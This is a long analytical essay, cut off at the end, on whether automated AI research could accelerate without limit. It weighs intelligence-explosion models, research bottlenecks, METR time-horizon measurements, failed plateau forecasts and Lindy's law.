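Davidson and Houlden started from the human brain. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They guessed that training an AI system able to do all AI research would take 10²⁸, so efficiency could improve 10,000-fold before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They widened this to a range of 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

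Davidson and Houlden then estimated how much better than the brain a learner could be. People take in little information for the size of their brains, which might leave room for an improvement of 10 to 100,000 times. Human experts also spend only part of their time learning their subject (a possible gain of 3 to 10 times) and learn from imperfect materials (3 to 300 times). Multiplying these three gains by four others, such as the gain from escaping the physical constraints on brain tissue, gives a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lowered the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice.

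Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the ceiling from independent evidence, as epidemiologists can with the size of a population, but their evidence is much weaker. The brain shows that its own learning efficiency is possible, but nothing yet built or evolved shows that the further gains are. The largest of these gains, a factor of up to 100,000, comes from applying to the brain a rule about how much text a language model of a given size should be trained on. Davidson and Houlden say that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, and that the total would far exceed any gain measured so far, such as the roughly 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

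The assumed ceiling affects the simulation long before software gets near it. If r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range, the slowdown begins after fewer than two orders of magnitude of improvement.

The simulation gave a 57% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and an 18% chance for ten years of progress. The initial speed-up alone would often be enough for three years. Fitting in ten years requires a ceiling more than ten factors of ten away, and returns that stay favourable until software is close to that ceiling. In another version, which starts before research is fully automated, Davidson and Houlden used higher values of r and moved the ceiling to between 9 and 19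 factors of ten away. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose from 17% to 32%.

Their estimate of r also depends on the ceiling. They started from a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software and raised it to 1.7 after several adjustments. They then subtracted 0.5, because by 2030 software should be closer to its limit, which they put about ten orders of magnitude away. If the limit were only five orders of magnitude away, the same calculation would subtract about 1.0, leaving r at 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. The simulation can therefore be used to work out what a given ceiling would imply, but not to estimate the ceiling.

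### The time needed for each round

The vertical asymptote at r above 1 also depends on the assumption that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that whether growth can have a vertical asymptote depends on the generation time.

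If every generation takes a month, a year has only 12 generations, and since each adds a finite amount of capability, the total at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains are. Capability can become infinite by some date only if the process completes infinitely many generations by then. This is possible if generations take 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because those times add up to two months. Shrinking times aren't always enough, since the sum of 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, but they can be small and even shrink slowly from one generation to the next.

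Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better method of basic training takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Quick changes such as software rewrites affect only a small part of the system, so they probably stop yielding improvements soon if the rest stays the same.

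He therefore considers a sequence of phases plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. A forecaster who saw growth rates rising in the second phase might expect them to keep rising indefinitely. The end of that phase would then look like a slowdown, although the ceiling could still be far away.

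Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will have a vertical asymptote. That depends on returns and generation times at every later level, and weak returns could follow strong ones, or the reverse. He treats returns that currently favour acceleration as limited evidence, and recommends that companies also measure and report their generation times.

Some measures of performance can reach infinity through ordinary progress. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in 10 tasks on average, and one that completes 99% fails once in 100. As the success rate rises to 100%, the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity. Ord applies this to time horizons. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind tested, however long, but it might still lack other abilities, such as learning from few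 examples.

### Frictions and bottlenecks

Sceptics usually argue from how AI research works in practice. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help improve models, but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert argues in part that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automating neural network design, but it never changed his job. He also thinks thousands of similar agents will tend to try the same things, and that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for them.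 People in the company would still decide which projects get the expensive chips.

Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to illustrate the problem. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast, no matter how many agents do the rest. Davidson and Houlden also assume diminishing returns to labour, but with no maximum speedup. In their median case, 10,000 times as much AI labour makes research about 16 times as fast, and adding more labour would make it faster still. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how well extra thinking can replace other inputs, especially experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one attempt it cites to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

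Experiments can be expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ways of building language models. Testing one proposal on a fairly small model could take about 45 GPU-hours, and the training would have required 25,600 tests, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours, costing more than $16 million.

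Lin and colleagues avoided running most experiments by having another language model predict the results from records of real ones. When the records stayed fixed, the predictor eventually ranked new proposals worse than chance, because training favoured proposals that it overrated. The researchers therefore periodically ran real tests on some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records. The trained model's proposals then did better in real tests than those of GPT-6-sol, a leading commercial model. Prediction can thus replace many experiments, as long as some real ones continue. But Lin and colleagues measured success by error in predicting text, the kind of narrow target that Lambert has in mind.

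Better AI could also pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) modelled an economy in which higher output finances further research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other fields led to a vertical asymptote within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this result if the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. Much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether it would. Ord's analysis also suggests that growth would stop following the equation before the asymptote, because chip factories take years to build.

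These bottlenecks limit the speed of progress more directly than they limit the level AI systems eventually reach. If Amdahl's law limits research to ten times its present pace, the systems will still reach the level human researchers would eventually have reached, in a tenth of the time. A bottleneck produces a ceiling only if some necessary input stops growing and nothing can replace it.

### Are good ideas running out?

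The philosopher David Thorstad made one of the fullest sceptical cases in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that any slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and that hardware will run into physical constraints. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He thinks a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

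Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, so r was very roughly 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Better chips didn't cause runaway growth because the researchers were people, whose number didn't double whenever the chips improved.

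This weakens the objection when AI systems do the research, but doesn't remove it. The value of r is much less certain for AI software than for chips, and it could fall. Thorstad's argument would be strongest if r were already below 1 or fell below 1 soon after full automation, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case.

His point about intelligence and computing power depends partly on the scale. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in Elo ratings. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so we can't conclude from the shape of either curve that returns are diminishing. A ceiling depends less on the choice of scale, because if the rating levels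 off, so do the odds.

### One S-curve after another

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, suggested that AI would probably follow a series of S-curves. The curve for generative AI would flatten well short of superhuman general ability, and rapid progress would resume when developers found ways to add abilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Lambert describes progress since then in similar terms, writing that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." In his account, larger models brought the big gains up to 2023, and by 2025 developers had added models that reason at length before answering. Now they are improving the whole process by which agents carry out work.

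Suppose each new method can raise efficiency tenfold before it levels off. If a new method arrives every two years, efficiency grows tenfold every two years and has no ceiling. If the gaps between methods keep doubling, growth slows, but there is still no ceiling. Now suppose methods keep arriving, but each multiplies efficiency by only the square root of the previous method's factor, so the first multiplies it by 10, the second by about 3.2 and the third by about 1.8. Efficiency then has a ceiling at 100 times its starting level. In all three cases, the record when the first method has levelled off shows the same tenfold rise followed by a plateau.

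To estimate the ceiling of the whole process, a forecaster therefore has to judge how many methods are still undiscovered and how much each could add. Lambert expects current AI systems to be very good at refining existing methods, but he doubts that they will find the next major one, the kind that opens a new category of AI. If he is right, automation would bring each S-curve to its top sooner without making the next one start earlier.

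Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that soon ends. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same. If AI research makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Even if that step became free, efficiency could at most double until someone improved the other one. Some parts also have a low ceiling of their own. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can gain at most a factor of two.

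AI systems are likely to help first with the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. It is harder to check whether a new network design is better, because that can take a full training run. Early acceleration could therefore come mostly from parts with little room left for improvement, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it would set the ceiling too high, whereas the usual error with fitted S-curves is to set it too low.

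The limits may also differ between domains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The broad abilities could level off while the narrow ones accelerate if progress in the broad ones depends on data that AI research can't produce. Ord similarly suggests that even unlimited computation might not make current methods excel at tasks whose results can't be scored reliably.

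### Physical limits

Physics sets a very high ceiling on any process. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a current AI chip uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could in principle become more than 100,000 times as efficient before reaching this limit. The energy supply is also a distant constraint. Ord notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, so a civilisation that used all of the Sun's light would still be using very little of the energy that exists, though expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.

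Ord distinguishes several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far below the best possible algorithm. Training data may not contain what a system needs to learn certain skills. A process could also stall before reaching any of these limits if its first systems aren't good enough to find the available improvements. Self-improvement might therefore stop well short of perfect rationality, which discussions sometimes assume is the only stopping point, and two such processes could stop at different levels.

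Physical limits rule out the infinite ability that some of the equations produce. They don't help much to predict whether AI research will stall slightly below human ability or far above it, because physics easily allows both. The brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that at least human ability is physically possible.

### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop can already keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past models, they estimated that software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. They also took the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. In that case, each extra point has to make research about 15%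 more productive, or the loop weakens with each cycle.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. Technical workers in another survey the paper cites reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling is only about 4% per point.

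The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the 9% figure would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and think the benefit per point has been rising.

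Two of them also wrote a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They find that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their condition describes the strength of the loop at one time, so the acceleration might be temporary. A loop that passed the threshold next year could fall below it later.

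Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The share was below 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a six-point scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

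These are the company's own figures, based on internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

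The index has a maximum of 100%, which would mean that AI leads all the research. It doesn't measure how much that research could still achieve. A company could reach 100% and find that ideas had run out, or stay at 50% for years while its models kept improving.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its exponential curves are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves, because no flattening is visible so far. The absence of flattening is some evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but much weaker evidence against a higher one.

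## How have predictions of an AI plateau fared?

Some researchers think they already see the flattening that Anthropic can't find, and others announced it as early as 2024. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check against what AI systems did next. Most of the checks rely on one measure, METR's time horizon, so they can't be more reliable than that measure.

### METR's time horizon

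To avoid the ceiling of an ordinary test, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure with no maximum, based on how long tasks take a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to attempt the same tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For each AI system, it then fits the curve

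ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants for that system. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. For example, a system that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. The system itself may need only a few minutes for those tasks.

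This logistic curve describes how one system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, not whether progress levels off. To measure the trend in progress, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against the release date. For the leading systems from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is nearly elevenfold every two years. Kwa and colleagues predicted that if this trend continued, within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

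*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and early data alone can't show where the curve would level off.

### An S-curve fitted to 15 models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to data on the 15 models that METR had classed as leading at their release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had begun to slow eight months before they released the paper.

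The paper doesn't state a ceiling, but its logistic curve implies one of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models on either side of the inflection date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, and the curve typically missed the data by about five minutes.

The table shows some of the measurements, in minutes. Ge and colleagues used the old task suite, which METR (2026) replaced with the new one in January.

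| Model | Release | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

Ge and colleagues reached a different conclusion from METR partly because they measured errors differently. They minimised the squared error in minutes. A 10% error is about half a minute for GPT-4 and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so after squaring, the second error counts about a thousand times as much. METR minimises the squared error in the logarithm of the minutes, where a 10% error counts the same for every model.

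The fit in minutes therefore mostly describes the models of 2025. Their horizons rose in roughly a straight line, by about 13 minutes a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the best fit put the middle of the curve in 2025. The older models had almost no effect on the fit because their errors are small when measured in minutes. For example, an S-curve with roughly these values gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, which would be a very large error on a logarithmic scale.

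METR's method gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model, so it can be slow to reflect a recent change. But Ge and colleagues, by minimising the error in minutes, gave the most weight to the least certain measurements, because the errors in these measurements are roughly proportional to the horizon. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), puts the errors at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% confidence interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

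Ge and colleagues' comparison of the two curves has a related problem. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but these errors were calculated in minutes, and METR didn't fit its curve to minimise error in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair. They also judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

### A second model, with two S-curves

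Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation of the trend. In their second model, a system's time horizon is proportional to

base × (1 + c × reasoning),

where c is a constant and "base" and "reasoning" are both S-curves over time. "Base" stands for what a model can do without special training in reasoning. The second factor counts only for models that developers have trained to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Because the two factors multiply, growth in one can make up for levelling off in the other.

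Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which several S-curves, one for each technology, multiply and their inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, then at a lower rate each time a technology levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. The percentage growth rate therefore never rises. In METR's data it has risen. On the old suite, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period from 2019 but 109 days for models released since the start of 2024. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because its reasoning factor switches on partway through.

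The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, unless a new breakthrough of similar size occurred. The forecast did not include an estimate of how likely such a breakthrough was.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The ICML version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats the caveat. It would therefore be unfair to treat their ceiling of 200 minutes as a confident prediction. The ceiling is still a fair test of their method, because it follows from the inflection point, which was their main evidence that growth had begun to slow.

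### What happened next

METR had already published a measurement above the 200-minute ceiling. It reported 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but that model isn't among the 15. The measurement's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone didn't rule out the ceiling.

The next results exceeded the implied ceiling by much more. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. The model's time horizon now stands at 11 hours 59 minutes, about 3.6 times the ceiling. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", or nearly five times the ceiling.

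These figures come from the new task suite, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. Of the models that METR measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase in its horizon, at 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 would exceed that even if its true horizon were only half the estimate, or about 360 minutes. Alexander Barry, in another note for METR (2026), describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, too little to change the conclusion.

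The exact size of the gap is much less certain. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new suite have times from people who did them, and the other times are estimates. The figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a sign that the model was near the limit of the test.

The second model did better because it allowed growth to continue into 2026, but its plateau was probably also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve is at half its final value at its inflection point, so if the base was nearly flat by then, the total could at most double afterwards, to perhaps 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level in February, and Mythos Preview probably passed it. The change of suite and the wide error margins could account for much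 of this difference, so the evidence against the second model is weaker than that against the first.

The original exponential trend didn't predict these results either. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken the leading model to about 197 minutes by February 2026, almost exactly the level of the supposed ceiling. The actual figure was more than three times as high, so on this evidence both forecasts were far too low.

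### What the time horizon can and can't settle

The later measurements rule out a ceiling of about three hours, but they are compatible with many higher ones. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. At 16 hours, its proportional growth rate would be only 16% lower than at the beginning. Nobody could detect such a small change with measurements that may be wrong by a factor of two.

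In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four trends to METR's data up to GPT-5.2, which came out shortly before Opus 4.6. One trend was exponential, two were faster than exponential and one levelled off. All four fit about equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the two faster trends in late 2027 or early 2028. The trend that levelled off almost never reached one month.

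METR's method for estimating time horizons assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method did on all 12 of their criteria.

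Difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumed for most lengths, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task is only a little harder than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. METR's chart shows both tenfold steps as the same size, so some of the rise in the GPT-4 era reflects less progress than it appears to. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly change, so the results against the three-hour ceiling stand. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential rise.

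Their analysis also affects how we should read a future plateau. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and the relation between length and difficulty may not hold beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply with length from there, the time horizon could stall even while AI systems improved steadily. If difficulty hardly rises, a small improvement could raise the horizon enormously. To tell which had happened, we would need to look at the tasks' difficulty as well as their length. Nguyen and Fithian also estimate ability without converting it into time, and on a suitable scale their results nearly match METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of time.

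The time-horizon data mainly cover software tasks. In Kwa's note, horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on such tasks.

### The "wall" of late 2024

An earlier prediction of a plateau grew out of reports about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had for years improved their models by adding data and computation at this stage. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Within days, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Commentators then made the broader claim that AI had hit a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's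 chief executive, replied online that "there is no wall".

Sutskever may well have been right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model that it removed from its API that July. Ge and colleagues later estimated that base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, within two weeks of the first reports. They too say many researchers thought progress was levelling off before training in reasoning set off a second wave.

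The broader claim did badly. On METR's old suite, the longest horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of ability. It compared how well several types of curve predicted data not used to fit them, a stricter test than the one Ge and colleagues used. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models.

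The commentators mistook the ceiling of one method for the ceiling of the whole process. They could have avoided this mistake without foreseeing any discovery, because OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the reports, and the same Reuters article described the model's approach as the new direction AI companies were taking. But nobody could know in November 2024 how far the new method would go.

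### Levelling off, predicted again and again

Other fields have longer records of predicting a plateau too early. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives three examples, including the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted and forecasts of solar power. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual solar installations would stay near that year's level. Instead, they rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023.

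The agency describes its projections as scenarios, which show what would happen under stated policies without predicting that those policies will stay the same. Several governments strengthened theirs, which partly excuses the errors. However, people widely used the scenarios as forecasts, and panel prices also fell much faster than the agency assumed.

The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. Successive editions projected that the decline would soon slow or reverse, but the rates kept falling. In South Korea, the number of births per woman fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before a slight recovery. The UN's method assumes that very low birth rates will eventually stop falling and recover somewhat, so its projections for such countries tend to turn upwards from whatever level the rate has reached. This is the same problem as predicting a ceiling,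 except that the limit is a floor.

The UN and the energy agency assumed a levelling off rather than inferring one from S-curves fitted to data, so their errors can't be explained by the bias that pulls a fitted inflection point towards the date of the forecast. When the trend continued, they moved the starting point of the projection and kept the assumption. Someone who predicts an AI plateau every year because "no trend lasts forever" would do the same, and would eventually be right without having known anything about when the plateau would come.

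### Trends that stopped or slowed

Alexander also includes a trend that did level off. The record for the fastest aircraft rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An American SR-71 set that record in 1976, and it still stands. The first official record by a jet, in 1945, was 976 km/h, so the record doubled about every 17 years between 1945 and 1976. At that pace, the record today would be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

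The limit of 3,500 km/h existed because, as Alexander notes, nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967. A forecaster who studied only engines would have missed the economic limit. The equivalent risk for AI is that funding runs out before researchers run out of ideas.

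The best-known AI forecast that overestimated the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people soon afterwards. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, events the scenario places two years ahead would take about three years.

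The figure is rough because the authors graded their own work and combined several different measures into a single percentage. Their error also differs from predicting a false plateau, because progress was slower than they had expected but still fast. A delay of one year in three is a small error compared with predicting a ceiling that a model exceeded more than threefold within weeks. But they made the comparison after less than a year, and events in 2025 could not test the boldest claims in *AI 2027*, which concern what happens after AI systems take over research.

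Alexander has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote a forecast that depends on the trend continuing. His examples are real, but he chose them to support his case.

### Why these cases don't give an error rate

The three failures on Alexander's list show that the error rate of plateau predictions isn't zero, but we can learn almost nothing else about the rate from them. If forecasters had made 100 predictions that some trend was about to level off, he could have written the same list whether 90 had come true or only ten.

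Someone who expects a plateau could just as easily collect failed predictions of continued growth, such as von Foerster's population curve, the airspeed trend and perhaps *AI 2027*. Successful predictions of a plateau are harder to find because they make dull stories, and few people remember, for example, who first said that aircraft wouldn't keep getting faster.

To estimate an error rate, we would have to choose the trends and forecast dates before looking at the outcomes, then count every success and failure. Even then, the count could mislead, because twenty annual solar projections that share the same assumption are closer to one mistake than to twenty. Whether a prediction looks right can also depend on when we check it. A 1970 prediction that airspeed records were nearly over would have looked wrong in 1976 and has looked better every year since.

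Vague predictions would distort the count further. A prediction that progress will level off eventually can never be proven wrong, unlike a predicted ceiling of 200 minutes, which could be proven wrong within two weeks. A fair count would have to leave out the vague predictions, which make up much of the public argument about AI. For trends that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, which uses a trend's age to judge how much longer it will last.

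## What probabilities should an unknown ceiling get?

Lindy's law requires only the age of a trend. A forecaster who knows more can start with a range of possible ceilings and drop the ones that growth has already ruled out, or work out limits from what the process consumes. These approaches can give very different probabilities, mostly because each depends on a choice that the data don't determine.

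### How long the trend has lasted

According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982. The name comes from an anecdote about Lindy's, a delicatessen whose regulars used comedians' past exposure to predict how long their careers would last.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a similar rule in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall. The Wall was eight years old, and he had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special point in its lifetime, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of that lifetime. If a quarter of it had passed, the Wall would stand for another 24 years, and if three quarters had passed, for another two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall's remaining lifetime would fall between those two figures. The Wall fell 20 years later, and he published the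 argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

By the same reasoning, something of age A will last at least another t years with probability

A / (A + t),

because this is the chance that we are seeing it in the first A/(A + t) of its life. The chance that it ends within t years is t/(A + t).

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The trend then has a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 7/14, or 50%, chance of lasting at least seven more, so its median remaining life is seven years.

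The mean is infinite. The trend has a chance of 7/8 of lasting at least one more year, 7/9 of lasting two, 7/10 of lasting three, and so on. The expected number of further full years is the sum of these chances, which grows without limit. Alexander's claim that such a trend should last another seven years "on average" is therefore true of the median but not the mean.

Mandelbrot's own version sets the mean remaining life equal to the age. This squares Gott's chance of survival, so the trend has a (7/9)², or 60%, chance of lasting two more years, and its chance of ending by then rises to 40%. Ord also describes a version from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it gets too low and the thing ends. The chance of survival is then the square root of Gott's figure, and the chance of ending within two years is only 12%. We can't tell from the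 record of AI progress which version to use. Alexander says he doesn't know what his assumption about the distribution means for AI.

### When did the trend begin?

The start date affects the answer even more than the choice of version. The table applies Gott's rule to four dates, with ages as of May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, an earlier date that Alexander mentions | 9 | 18% |
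| 2019, his preferred date | 7 | 22% |
| November 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 3.5 | 36% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* rightly treats the choice of start date as a matter of making a loose claim precise. But the claim can be made precise in several ways, and people who argue about AI don't always say which they mean. If the trend is "AI keeps improving by one method or another", 2019 is a reasonable start date, or even a late one. If it is "AI improves at the recent pace", 2024 is better, because METR's time horizon has doubled faster since then.

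Gott's argument gives some support to the ChatGPT date. It assumes that we ask our question at a random moment, but before AI became impressive, few people asked how long its progress would last. The random moment therefore falls within the period when people ask, and we should measure the age of AI progress from the start of that period.

A trend can also end by speeding up. Alexander applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape", and the change in 2024 was an acceleration. The 54% is the chance of any such change within two years, so the chance of a plateau in that time must be lower if another acceleration is possible.

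Alexander thinks that people who say AI will never reach some level should either give a model of the process or explain why they don't expect what Lindy's law predicts. This is a fair demand to make of people who expect progress to stop at any moment. But the law also counts against confident claims that progress will continue for a long time, since it gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting ten more years and a 26% chance of lasting twenty.

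### Years, computation or doublings?

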